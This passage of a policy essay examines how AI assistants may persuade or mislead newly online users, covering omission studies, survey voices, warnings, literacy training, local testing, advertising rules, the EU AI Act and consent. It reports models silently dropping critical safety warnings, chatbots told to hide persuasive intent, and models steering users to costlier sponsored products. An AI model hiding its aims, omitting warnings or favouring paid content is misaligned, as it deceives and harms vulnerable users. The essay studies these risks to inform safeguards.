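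These results matter for services such as Viamo's phone line in Zambia, where callers have had to ask their questions in English. Software also has to turn their speech into text, which could add errors. Asking in a local language would remove the need for fluent English, but a model has much less text to learn from in Bemba than in English, so its answers may well be worse. The tests with biographies and translated requests used only English, so they can't show how much worse.

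The effect of language is also easy to confuse with that of education. *MIRA* (2026), a bilingual test of medical answers, separates the two by varying the language of a question independently of whether it uses medical terms. A good test must also allow for simplification, since a short answer may be what the user needs. The multilingual *HealMed* (2026) gives an answer full marks for completeness if it contains everything essential for a clinically appropriate response, even if it omits other details.

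### When simple means incomplete

Newer models sometimes leave out essential information when they simplify. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested five models on 100 everyday decisions about health, money, law and safety. Each question came with a few facts about the user that created a risk. For example, someone with an attached garage might ask where to put a generator, and a good answer would have to warn about carbon monoxide. Cahyono changed the description of the user in the assistant's memory and counted how many answers omitted a critical point.

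| Model | Omissions with neutral memory | Omissions if the user "prefers short, simple answers" | Increase if the user is anxious and bad with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 10 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 12 points |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 6 points (could be chance) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 7 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 3 points (could be chance) |

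The last column compares the note about anxiety with three irrelevant notes, to allow for the extra length. This result is the closest of these to Poole-Dayan and colleagues' experiment, because the user has not asked for anything to be left out. The models seem to have left information out because the user was anxious. They often mentioned the omission, but when the user preferred short answers, between 78 and 96 per cent of the answers with omissions gave no sign that anything was missing.

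Short answers can be safe. Given the same preference for brevity, Gemini answered in 23 words and still told the user to keep the generator at a safe distance.

Simplifying can also turn information into a recommendation. Twenty of the decisions depended on the user's own priorities, such as whether to take a train or a plane with two young children. With neutral memory, the models picked an option without explaining the trade-off in at most 3 per cent of answers. With a stored preference for short answers, Gemini did so 38 per cent of the time and DeepSeek 33 per cent, while GPT-6 Luna stayed at 3 per cent. An explicit request to keep things simple raised even Luna's rate to 30 per cent. A newcomer who asks for a simple explanation may therefore get a recommendation instead, although nobody intended to persuade her.

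An AI wrote these scenarios and two other AIs graded the answers, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Cahyono also did not test real newcomers. Still, people who use a phone line or read with difficulty have good reason to ask for short answers, and those answers could leave out warnings that a more confident reader would get.

### What people tell a friendly voice

An assistant also affects how much people reveal. *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (Maurya, 2026) compared six ways of asking 315 married women in rural Uttar Pradesh and Bihar the same ten questions. None of the women had an undergraduate degree, and 38 per cent had no formal schooling. The questions started with age and education and moved on to whether the woman could go out alone, how she managed her periods, whether she used contraception and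 who decided about having another child.

Maurya consulted local ASHAs about voices and forms of address. The two most elaborate versions spoke slowly and respectfully, reassured women who hesitated, and reminded them that they could skip any question. The last version also used familiar forms of address and signs of listening such as "hmm".

| Way of asking | Average share of questions answered |
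|---|---|
| Volunteer reading from a paper form | 46% |
| Web form | 51% |
| Synthetic voice on a web page | 68% |
| Synthetic voice by phone | 74% |
| Respectful conversational voice by phone | 83% |
| The same with local dialect and signs of listening | 89% |

The increase was large, but the versions were not assigned at random. Each of the 21 volunteers used a single method with 15 women, and only three or four volunteers used each method. A tactful volunteer or a more open village could therefore have influenced the results. Maurya found no significant differences between volunteers who used the same method, but the check could easily have missed some because there were so few volunteers. The difference between the last two versions could also be due to chance, so the familiar address and the "hmm" may have added little.

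Maurya did not check whether the answers were true, and some women may have said whatever would get them through the call. Many declined to answer some questions, and only 86 of the 315 answered the last one, about who decided whether to have another child.

Nobody told the women or the ASHAs that the voice was an AI, so we can't conclude that the women confided in it because a machine would not gossip. They may have thought they were talking to a patient stranger, and might have said either more or less if they had known.

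The study does not measure persuasion, because the women were answering questions rather than receiving advice. It does suggest that a patient, respectful voice keeps people talking for longer, which would be as useful to someone selling loans as to someone studying women's autonomy. The seller would also learn more about each customer. For example, if a woman said she couldn't spend money without permission, the seller would know to persuade the person who gives it as well.

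### Who gains from an imperfect assistant?

Newcomers could get worse answers than other people and still benefit more, because they may have fewer good alternatives. In the example of the two women, suppose the first would make the right decision 80 per cent of the time without the assistant, and the second 60 per cent. Following advice 80 per cent of the time, the first gains 0.8 × (95 − 80) = 12 percentage points and the second gains 0.8 × (85 − 60) = 20. In general,

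gain = q × (r − b)

where

- q is how often a person follows the assistant;
- r is how often the assistant is right for that person;
- b is how often the person would be right without it.

The formula assumes that people follow good and bad advice equally often, so readiness to trust affects the size of a gain or loss but not which one occurs. A farmer who already makes the right choice about her own maize 90 per cent of the time would lose 4 points by following the second woman's assistant. She might do better to use it for an unfamiliar disease, where r could be lower but b would be lower still.

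Even the smaller models in Cahyono's test can give good advice. With neutral memory, 84 to 96 per cent of the five models' answers contained every critical point. Many people with a question about a generator or a loan have nobody nearby who could advise them as well. But the test scored only the models' answers and didn't measure what people understood from them or did afterwards.

Finding b requires a comparison with people who do not have the assistant. In the trial of a vaccine chatbot for Chinese parents, which included such a group, parents with the chatbot made more vaccination appointments and consulted more health professionals than parents without it. Counts of users cannot provide this comparison. The repeated calls to Viamo's line in Zambia are good evidence that people found the service worth using, at least while it was free. But people who got no use out of it would have stopped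 calling, and those who never tried it may have had less need of it or more trouble with English.

A trial in Nigeria may provide better evidence on assistants for people without smartphones. In *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline*, the health non-profit PATH describes a toll-free line it set up with Viamo for community health workers in Kano and Oyo states. Workers can call from a basic phone, ask about a patient and hear an AI-generated reply. Their training helps them notice bad advice, so even a good result would not show that patients could safely use the line directly.

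The right measure of benefit also depends on the purpose of the conversation. Sehgal and colleagues count an informed refusal of contraception as a legitimate outcome, because good counselling helps a woman make her own decision. Her refusal would count as a failure under a persuasion rate. An operator that judged its assistant only by how many women accepted a method could improve the figure by leaving out the side effects.

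## Safeguards before and after deployment

Companies, governments and charities can warn and train users, restrict paid messages, test an assistant before release and monitor it afterwards. Nobody appears to have tested any of these safeguards on newly online users talking to a persuasive AI. The evidence comes from experienced internet users who talked to one and from people with little internet access who judged news stories.

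### Warnings

The best evidence for warnings comes from two experiments by Orchinik and Rand with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a language model, some participants read a 57-word notice explaining that such models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. The model then tried to change participants' minds, usually by arguing against their initial position.

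In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48.1 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 36.8 to 59.5), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Some participants in the second experiment were also told which side the model would argue for, but this made no clear difference. Slightly more people dropped out after seeing a warning (10 to 12 per cent, against 8 per cent without one), but leaving out the group with the most dropouts barely changed the result.

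The true reduction in persuasion may be larger than 48 per cent. People who start with an extreme view tend to give a more moderate answer when asked again, even if nobody has persuaded them. Some of the change among unwarned participants probably happened this way, and no warning could have prevented it.

The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI. The estimated fall was 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, and a fall of more than about 2.4 points is unlikely. This is encouraging, because a warning that put people off AI assistants would also deprive them of good advice. But the experiments covered only contested political questions, so they don't show whether warned people would also reject sound advice about a vaccine.

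The content of a notice also matters. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, asked 1,500 British adults to talk to a campaign's chatbot about a policy. The chatbot moved their views by 12.6 points without a notice and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. When the label came with the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its persuasive goal, the effect fell to 6.3 points. The label alone probably failed because, even without it, 98 to 99 per cent of participants knew they were talking to an AI.

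Newcomers might learn more from being told that they are talking to an AI. A caller who hears a natural voice may not realise that it belongs to a machine, or that an organisation can tell the machine what to argue. Nobody told the women in Maurya's survey in rural India that the voice was an AI. However, knowing this could increase trust among people who think machines are infallible, as some Indian health workers seemed to.

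A warning could also work less well on newcomers if it mainly reminds people of what they already know. An American who reads that AI can present one side of an issue can think of election ads and salespeople. Someone with fewer such memories may not know what to look for. A relative who operates the phone may skip the notice, and a person with no other source may follow the advice despite her doubts. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also caution that the effect may weaken with repetition, which matters for people who use an assistant daily.

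A warning that halves persuasion in both groups also halves newcomers' added vulnerability. For example, if an assistant moves newcomers by 16 points and experienced users by 12, the warning reduces these effects to 8 and 6 points, and the gap shrinks from 4 points to 2. If the warning halves persuasion only among experienced users, the gap grows to 10 points, although newcomers are no more persuadable than before.

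The American notice would take about 23 seconds to read aloud, a long wait for a caller with a question. A spoken version should be shorter, in the caller's own language and free of terms such as "large language model". It might run: "You are talking to a machine. The health ministry pays for it and wants you to have the vaccine. It can be wrong. To ask a nurse, press nine." That takes about 12 seconds. A different voice from the assistant's would make the notice harder to mistake for part of the answer. Researchers should ask listeners to explain the notice in their own words, and count how many people the notice puts off a vaccine they would otherwise have wanted.

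Few operators will volunteer such a notice. The British participants who saw the chatbot's instructions thought worse of the campaign's methods and supported stronger penalties against it. Operators can also lie about their aims, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

### Training and fact-checks

Training takes longer than a warning but could give people skills they can use with any source. A single session may not be enough. *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (Badrinathan, 2021) tested one such session with 1,224 adults in the Indian state of Bihar during the 2019 election. Interviewers visited them at home for up to an hour, showed them how to trace a photograph's origin and use a fact-checking website, and explained why four political rumours were false. A control group heard about plastic pollution instead.

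Two weeks later, the trained group was no better on average at spotting false stories. Supporters of the ruling party became slightly worse at spotting stories that favoured it. The training had little room to help, though, because participants correctly rejected about 10 of the 12 false stories on average.

These participants were not complete newcomers, since each had their own phone, WhatsApp and at least six months of internet access. Only one household in five had anyone who qualified. Badrinathan (2020), the working-paper version, reports that people in the control group with better digital skills recognised fewer of the false stories as false. If inexperience made people credulous, one would expect the opposite, but skilled users may also have spent more time on WhatsApp and seen the rumours more often.

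A longer programme in Bihar had much better results. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers and a state agency offered after-school courses to about 13,600 students aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages. In a randomly chosen half of the villages, students had four 90-minute lessons on health misinformation over 14 weeks, did homework, and practised skills such as answering a parent who repeats a rumour at dinner. Students in the other villages learned conversational English. Only 11.5 per cent of the students owned a phone and 19 per cent used the internet, so many were likely to come online later.

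After the course, trained students were better than the students who took English lessons at telling true health claims from false ones, by 0.32 of a standard deviation. Four months later, the advantage was still 0.26 among the 2,059 students in a follow-up. The trained students were also better at judging political stories (0.31), which the lessons had not covered, and their parents were better at judging health claims (0.27). At first the trained students became slightly more doubtful of true claims, but this effect was gone by the follow-up.

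The course differed from the home visits in its length, teachers, subject and age group, so the extra sessions may not explain its success. The researchers also recruited the misinformation and English teachers separately, so better teachers could account for some of the gain. Students from households with mobile internet did not consistently gain more or less than the others.

Amar and colleagues estimate the cost at $4.84 per student, or less than $1 if existing public school teachers were used and start-up costs were left out. The cheaper version may not work as well. The researchers hired their own teachers because those in Bihar's public schools are often overburdened or absent.

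The students judged short written claims, which is easier than arguing with an assistant that has an answer to every objection. But the course also taught them to consider who is a suitable authority on a subject, such as a community health worker for a question about health, and that lesson should carry over to conversations with an assistant.

Adults who have left school need another form of training. In South Africa, Africa Check sent people three fact-checks every two weeks for six months over WhatsApp, as texts or podcasts. The trial had 8,947 adult Facebook users, according to J-PAL's *Combating Misinformation using Fact-Checking via WhatsApp in South Africa*. The Duke Center for International Development reports that recipients got better at identifying new political and health misinformation, especially when the researchers paid them to follow the fact-checks. Short texts and podcasts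 with an empathetic tone worked best. Recipients also became more doubtful of social media content and less willing to share it, according to EGAP's *Mercury Project Spotlight*.

The larger effect with payment suggests that much of the difficulty is getting people's attention. Fact-checkers can also correct only the claims they see. They are likely to come across a popular rumour on Facebook, but they will see an assistant's private answer only if the user shares it.

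### Testing by place and language

Developers can find some problems by testing a model before deployment. They should not rely on tests from another country, since Akbulut and colleagues found that results in India often differed from those in Britain and the United States. King explains that Google DeepMind has added harmful manipulation to its safety framework on an exploratory basis, but is looking for capabilities that people could misuse to cause severe harm. A model without such capabilities could still give a Zambian farmer bad advice. DeepMind had also not yet studied manipulation by voice, which would matter most to callers without a smartphone.

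A local test should use the language, the type of phone and the kinds of question that callers will use. Checking the answers is fairly cheap. Suppose local doctors review replies to n typical health questions and find none that are dangerous. If the true share of dangerous answers is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. Setting it to 5 per cent gives the highest share that is still plausible:

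(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If doctors review 300 answers and find them all safe, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 in 100 is dangerous. To be equally confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, they need to review 3,000 answers and find them all safe. At three minutes per answer, that takes 150 hours for each language.

Before anyone sees the test results, the developer should set a threshold for delaying deployment, because a company that has announced a launch date will be tempted to accept whatever result it gets. For example, it could commit to withholding health advice in Bemba until tests indicate that fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers are dangerous. Advice on sowing dates could have a looser threshold.

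Measuring added vulnerability costs far more, because the basic experiment described earlier needs about 8,700 people. Requiring such an experiment in every language before release would keep assistants out of most small languages. A few large studies, perhaps funded jointly by developers and governments, could first establish whether newcomers are more vulnerable.

Even a well-run test can miss problems if real callers ask different questions from the ones the doctors reviewed. Operators should add questions from actual calls to the test, and repeat it whenever the developer changes the model or the operator changes the model's instructions.

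### Paid and political messages

Testing is of limited use if someone can later pay to change the answers. OpenAI and Perplexity leave the answer unchanged and add any advertisement separately, according to *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in AI assistants. Meta uses conversations with its assistant to choose ads elsewhere in its apps, but excludes conversations about politics, health and religion. The companies set these policies themselves and can change them.

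Keeping ads out of the answer matters because an AI assistant can be very effective at selling. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 people choose an e-book using a search engine or an AI assistant. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books for promotion. People chose one of these books 61.2 per cent of the time when an assistant tried to persuade them, and 22.4 per cent of the time with ordinary search placement. "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the assistant's effect. When the researchers told the model to hide its intent, participants detected the promotion less than 10 per cent of the time.

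Choosing an e-book is a low-stakes decision, and people might be more careful with a loan. But models seem willing to promote expensive products too. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) follows up an earlier study in which most of 23 leading models, when gently encouraged by the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Users can defend themselves by asking for a table, as the title suggests. This was the most effective short request, and it cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open-source models and to zero in two OpenAI models. However, newcomers are unlikely to think of it, and a table is not much use on a phone call.

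A stronger safeguard would be to ban paid content from answers. Operators could still run advertisements in a separate message or a different voice if they named who paid. They should also not be allowed to instruct an assistant to favour a party or candidate. EU law already requires political advertisements to name their sponsors and, when they use personal data, to explain the targeting. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that this law does not cover AI chatbots.

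Some paid messages are useful. Viamo's clients fund campaigns against HIV, and banning all paid messages could take away the money that keeps the phone line free. A reasonable compromise would let funders pay for clearly identified campaigns, but not pay to change the answers to callers' own questions. The same rule should apply to governments, which might otherwise use a farming assistant to praise their record before an election.

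Outsiders cannot normally see an operator's instructions, so some violations will go unnoticed. Inspectors could call the line as ordinary users and ask the developer's unmodified model the same questions. If the line's answers consistently favoured one product or party more than the model's did, inspectors would be justified in demanding the instructions.

### A second source

Checking an assistant's advice may require paid data, and J-PAL notes that high data costs make it difficult for South Africans to reach other news sources online. A telecom company that exempts an assistant from data charges could also exempt a health service, a fact-checker and a rival assistant. A small free data allowance for any website would be better, because users could choose their own sources. Neither measure helps much if people check the advice with a rival assistant that runs on the same model and repeats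 the same mistakes.

Callers without internet access need a person they can ask. Viamo's assistant in Zambia answered roughly 29,000 questions a month between May 2023 and January 2025. If 2 per cent of them led to a ten-minute call with a nurse or farm adviser, the calls would take just under 100 hours a month. If 3 million people each asked one question a month, calls at the same rate would take 10,000 hours a month.

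Human advisers can be biased too. India's community health workers receive payments linked to sterilisation, so a woman asking about contraception might get better advice from someone on a fixed salary. Advice lines should therefore let callers choose whom they speak to. Health workers should still offer private conversations in person, because a woman whose husband controls the phone may have no other safe way to ask.

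### Monitoring, complaints and withdrawal

Facebook had too few Burmese speakers to deal with hate speech in Myanmar, and a company could easily make the same mistake with an assistant in a language with few speakers. Users need a way to complain by voice to a person who speaks their language. For instance, a caller could press a key after each answer and explain what was wrong.

Complaints will still miss most mistakes. Some people blame themselves when technology fails, as Kapania and her colleagues found in India, and others never learn that an answer was wrong. If 1 in 200 answers is dangerous, a service that answers 29,000 questions a month gives about 145 dangerous answers. If 1 per cent of those callers complain, the operator gets one or two complaints. Reviewers who read 1,000 answers chosen at random would expect to find five dangerous ones, and would have less than a 1 per cent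 chance of finding none. The operator should remove names and phone numbers before reviewers see the conversations, because people may have asked about pregnancy, debt or violence at home.

Someone must also have the power to withdraw the assistant. Viamo does not fully control the quality of ChatGPT's answers, but it could stop sending ChatGPT questions about medicines and play its older recorded messages instead. Callers would lose much less from the withdrawal of one subject than from the closure of the whole line.

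Operators may hesitate to withdraw an assistant because they would lose money or a client, so a regulator should also be able to order a withdrawal. But a government could call an assistant dangerous because it tells people about corruption. The regulator should therefore have to publish its reasons, and the operator should be able to challenge them in court.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act contains one of the few legal rules against using AI to exploit vulnerable people. Its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, as Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes. Point (b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system also has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour in a way that causes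 or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explains these terms when discussing point (a), a similar ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques. A system materially distorts behaviour when it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to do something they would not otherwise have done. The company need not have intended this. The harm may be physical, psychological or financial. To judge whether it is significant, regulators consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether small harms add up.

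A chatbot that talked poor people out of their savings would probably meet this test, but one that persuaded a farmer to buy slightly worse seed probably would not, even if it took advantage of her inexperience.

The EU AI Act does not cover most newly online people because they live outside the EU. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's territorial rules, which cover organisations that use AI systems if they are based in the EU or if the system's output is used there. A Zambian company serving Zambian callers is not covered. A European charity running a phone line in Zambia might be, but it is unclear whether a European regulator would act on harm to people there.

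Even within the EU, point (b) does not mention inexperience. A newcomer who is also very poor may be protected, because the Act's preamble gives extreme poverty as an example of a vulnerable situation. A man with an average income who first goes online at 50 probably would not be protected.

The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this rule. The amendment bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. A revised duty to promote AI literacy covers a company's staff and others who operate its systems, but not the public. Since August 2026, the Act has also required companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI, but telling people this made no difference to persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

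Some older consumer laws fit newcomers better. The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices protects groups who are especially vulnerable because of "credulity", age or infirmity. Brazil's 1990 consumer code forbids sellers to exploit a customer's weakness or ignorance, considering the person's age, health, knowledge or social condition. South Africa's Consumer Protection Act of 2008 forbids suppliers to knowingly exploit illiteracy or ignorance that leaves customers unable to protect their own interests. None of these rules depends on the AI Act's test of significant harm. But they were written for trade, so they may not apply to a free assistant run by a political party or a donor.

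### The cost of waiting

Safeguards can delay a useful service, and people with few alternatives lose most from the delay. The woman in the earlier example makes the right decision 60 per cent of the time on her own and follows an assistant's advice 80 per cent of the time. If the assistant is right 85 per cent of the time, she gains 20 percentage points. If three more months of work would make it right 90 per cent of the time, her gain would rise to 24 points. But she would lose 20 points a month during the wait and gain only 4 extra points a month afterwards, so she would need 15 months of use to make up the loss. If the developer could release the assistant now and still improve it three months later, she would be better off getting it now.

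A delay does protect her, however, if the assistant is worse than her own judgment. If it is right about drug doses only 50 per cent of the time, following it lowers her accuracy by 8 percentage points. Mistakes also differ in seriousness, since one fatal dose outweighs a great deal of good advice about sowing. It therefore makes sense to delay only some subjects rather than the whole assistant.

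Most safeguards need not delay deployment. An operator can add a warning or a complaint key in days, and schools can teach students about misinformation after an assistant is released. Facebook defended Free Basics by arguing that some internet was better than none. A similar argument is a good reason to release a useful assistant quickly, but it does not justify letting advertisers pay for the assistant's answers.

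The more serious danger is that companies will ignore small languages if each one requires separate tests. A hundred and fifty hours of doctors' time is trivial for a language with hundreds of millions of speakers, but may discourage a company from supporting one with 50,000. Governments and donors could pay for test questions that every developer can use. They would need to keep some of the questions secret, or developers could train their models to pass the test without making them safer.

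## Consent by individuals and by communities

Tests, audits and advertising rules leave most decisions to operators and regulators. Asking for consent gives some of those decisions to the people an assistant may influence. In medicine and research, informed consent means that a person receives the relevant information, understands it, chooses freely and can withdraw later. All four conditions may be missing for a first-time user of an assistant. An assistant also affects some people who never use it, which is a reason to consider asking whole communities for consent.

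### What a first-time user would be agreeing to

Disclosure is the easiest condition of consent to meet, but operators usually disclose the wrong thing. Consent screens describe what data an app collects and why, but an assistant needs very little personal data to persuade, because tailoring its answers to each person makes them only slightly more persuasive. A woman could refuse every request for her data and still hear a one-sided case for a loan. To consent to the persuasion, she would need to know who runs the assistant, who pays for it and what they want her to do. Sometimes even the operator can't tell her what to expect, because it doesn't fully control the model's replies.

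Informed consent requires understanding, which is hard to achieve with people who have never talked to an assistant. They can picture a salesman or a radio announcer, but neither answers every objection immediately, in private, for as long as the listener likes. A warning that the assistant may try to persuade them could mean as little as telling someone who has never drunk alcohol that it affects judgment. A demonstration might work better. The assistant could argue for painting the village well blue and then, in the same voice and just as confidently, for leaving it white. Nobody appears to have tried this with newcomers, but it would let them hear that the assistant's confidence depends on its instructions.

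Whether a choice is free depends on the alternatives. An assistant that costs nothing may be the only source of information a person can afford, and a farmer may worry that refusing the ministry's assistant will count against him when he applies for a subsidy. Consent under such pressure can still have value, just as a patient with only one doctor within fifty kilometres can still consent to an operation. But because of this pressure, operators should not take heavy use as a sign of approval.

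A user who withdraws consent can hang up and have her data deleted, but that does not undo what the assistant has persuaded her to believe. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the change in opinion faded within months, so some beliefs may drift back on their own, but this would not reverse a vote, a debt or a sterilisation that resulted from them. The assistant may also have persuaded her to keep using it, so it is poorly placed to ask whether she wants to stop.

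### Who presses "Allow"

Even on an ordinary consent screen, which covers only data, the person whose data it is often doesn't make the choice. For *I Just Press Allow*, Popuri, Sanghi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 50 new smartphone users aged 19 to 58 in Indian cities and their outskirts. Many left such decisions to someone else, often a son, a nephew or a neighbour. One domestic worker handed her phone to her son when a message requested access to her contacts. He tapped something and gave the phone back, and she didn't know what he had chosen. A tailor let a shopkeeper install a loan app for her. When she noticed it requesting access to her camera and text messages, he told her this was normal.

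The son probably meant well, but the shopkeeper may have had his own reasons for wanting the loan app on her phone. In both cases the company got permission from someone who would not bear the consequences.

Other participants pressed the button themselves but had little choice. A construction worker tried to book a ride with an app that requested access to her location, contacts and microphone. When she refused, the app would not open. After several attempts she allowed everything, and she has done so with every app since. "I feel like I'm not really choosing," she said. Popuri and colleagues call this compelled consent. She had understood enough to say no, so a clearer explanation would not have helped her.

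The participants cared about privacy. One woman replaced her profile photograph with a flower after strangers made unpleasant comments. A student opened a second Facebook account under another name, and another learned from YouTube how to hide apps from the brother who shared her phone. They were mostly guarding against people, such as prying relatives, harassers and fraudsters. A friendly AI assistant that secretly worked for an advertiser would not resemble any of these.

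The study has limits as evidence about newcomers. Popuri and colleagues recruited through acquaintances, community centres and phone shops, and chose people who did not know what their phones did in the background, so poor understanding was partly a condition for taking part. They had no comparison group of experienced users, who also have trouble with consent screens. *Nobody should control the end user* (Athar, Gosain and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 428 Indians whose education had probably made them familiar with the internet. Nearly half reported difficulty finding or using the "Reject" option on websites' cookie banners. An app that won't open without every permission compels experienced users as well. Handing the phone to a nephew is probably more typical of newcomers, though neither study measured the difference.

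### One phone, several people

Consent screens are also designed for phones with one user. *Privacy is not for me, it's for those rich women* (Sambasivan, Checkley and colleagues, 2018) describes how women in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh kept some privacy when their families expected them to share their phones and let relatives see what they did. The women locked their phones or particular apps, deleted content, used private modes or avoided some technology. In India, women make up 77 per cent of the people who use shared devices, according to a 2023 report cited by IFMR LEAD, an Indian research organisation.

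Phone locks do not always protect privacy. TARSHI's *On Knowing Too Much* reports that women in rural Punjab routinely gave their passwords to husbands, children and in-laws. Families accepted a locked phone as protection against outsiders, but not against relatives.

If five people share a phone and one of them accepts an assistant's terms, the other four have not consented. An assistant that remembers conversations might also mention a wife's question about contraception to her husband. On a shared phone, the safest default is to remember nothing between conversations and to ask for consent in each one. A telephone advice service also should not text a summary of its advice after a call.

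*Everyone Has Some Personal Stuff* (Ahmed, Haque and colleagues, 2019) explores another solution for Bangladesh, in which a person keeps a shared account for relatives to look at and stores private material separately. This could protect a woman's conversations with an assistant, but if her husband discovered the hidden account, he might take it as proof that she had done something wrong.

### What India's new notices can repair

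India will soon find out how much it can achieve by improving consent notices. *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* requires organisations to request consent in plain language and to offer the request in English or any of the 22 languages listed in the Constitution's Eighth Schedule. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* add that a notice must make sense on its own, itemise the data, give the purpose and explain how to withdraw consent or complain. The main duties begin on 13 May 2027, according to IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026).

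The twenty-two languages cover most Indians, but in the 2011 census about 3 per cent of the population, or some 40 million people, had a mother tongue outside the list. More than 10 million of them spoke Bhili, the language of one of India's largest tribal peoples. The census also counted Bhojpuri and Rajasthani as Hindi, so their speakers may get a notice in a form of Hindi they don't use at home. The provisions on notices do not require a spoken version for people who cannot read.

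Better notices would still help some people. Popuri and colleagues interviewed a homemaker who had scrolled through a long English text and pressed "Agree" because she could not understand it. A short recording in her own language might have told her what she was accepting. But Vota (2026), in *The Next Billion Users Will Not Read Your Consent Notices*, points out that translation does not help a woman whose nephew taps "Allow" before she sees the screen. It also does not help when refusing stops the app from working.

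Vota is right about notices, but the Act also requires consent to be free and unconditional, and limits it to the data that the stated purpose requires. In the Act's example, a telemedicine app asks for a patient's contact list. Even if she agrees, her consent does not cover the list, because the app can provide telemedicine without it. By the same reasoning, a ride app could use the construction worker's location but probably not her contacts. The government can fine companies up to 500 million rupees for most violations, according to the Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025). Enforcing this limit would help the construction worker more than any translation of the notice.

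How the law will treat consent given by relatives is less clear. The Act makes the company prove that the person herself consented, but the company can't tell a nephew's tap from his aunt's. Children under 18 generally need a parent's verifiable consent, but a 16-year-old who operates his mother's phone may end up consenting to his own account in her name. Teenagers do not seem to be careful substitutes for their parents. BOOM's *The Internet Isn't Built For India’s Teens* describes a survey of 1,277 Indian teenagers in which only 15 per cent had ever refused an app's request for permission.

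Since November 2026, Indian companies have been able to apply to register as consent managers, services that will let people review and withdraw all their permissions in one place. In *DPDP Dilemma*, Verma (2026) questions whether the Data Protection Board, which must register them, is ready. Even if it is, a newcomer who cannot manage one consent screen will probably ask the relative who handles that screen for them to operate the consent manager too.

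The Act gives governments more freedom than companies. The state can use a person's data to provide certain benefits and services without asking again if she has already consented for another benefit, or if the data are in an approved government database. A woman who signs up for a maternity programme may find that officials have also checked whether she qualifies for something else. This may well help her, but the same rule could let a ministry's AI assistant draw on records she gave for another reason.

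None of these rules covers persuasion itself. If an operator used a farmer's questions to decide which fertiliser to promote to him, it would have to say so in the notice. But it could promote the same fertiliser to everyone without using personal data, so there would be no data use for the farmer to refuse.

### Free, prior and informed consent

A person can choose not to call an assistant but cannot avoid living among neighbours who act on its advice. Community consent is permission given by a group or its representatives for something that affects all its members. The most developed legal form is free, prior and informed consent for Indigenous peoples. "Free" means without pressure or bribes, and "prior" means early enough that a refusal can still change the plan.

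The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) mentions free, prior and informed consent in several provisions, which the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2018) examined in a study. Under the Declaration, governments must consult Indigenous peoples in good faith, through the peoples' own institutions, to obtain their consent before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them or approving projects that affect their land. The Declaration is stricter about relocation, which it forbids without consent. Lawyers disagree about whether the other provisions give Indigenous peoples a veto or only require governments to seek agreement.

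The Declaration is not a treaty, so it legally binds governments only where national law or other international law gives it force. Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), adopted in 1989, is a treaty, but only about two dozen countries have ratified it, most of them in Latin America. Brazil has ratified it, but India and Zambia have not. The Convention requires governments to consult Indigenous and tribal peoples with the aim of reaching agreement or consent. In most cases, governments may go ahead if they honestly try to reach agreement and fail.

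Neither document mentions AI assistants. A ministry's plan to replace the farm advisers in an Indigenous area with an assistant would fairly clearly be an administrative measure affecting the people there. A phone mast on their land would also call for consultation, but an app that a young man downloads for himself probably would not. The duty to consult falls on governments, not directly on companies, though a company may have to wait for its licence while the government consults. Many newly online people are not Indigenous. A garment worker in Dhaka with her first smartphone gets no collective right from either document, even if she has had little exposure to media.

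The Declaration also gives Indigenous peoples the right to have their own media and to use other media without discrimination, so a government could not easily cite the Declaration to justify keeping an Indigenous village offline against the village's wishes.

### Permission from gatekeepers

Research ethics has a separate model for trials that assign whole villages, schools or clinics to a treatment. The *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) is the main international guidance. A gatekeeper is a person or body, such as a village council, that can speak for the group. When a trial may substantially affect the group's interests and a gatekeeper has legitimate authority over such decisions, researchers should get the gatekeeper's permission. They should also consult the group about how to run the trial.

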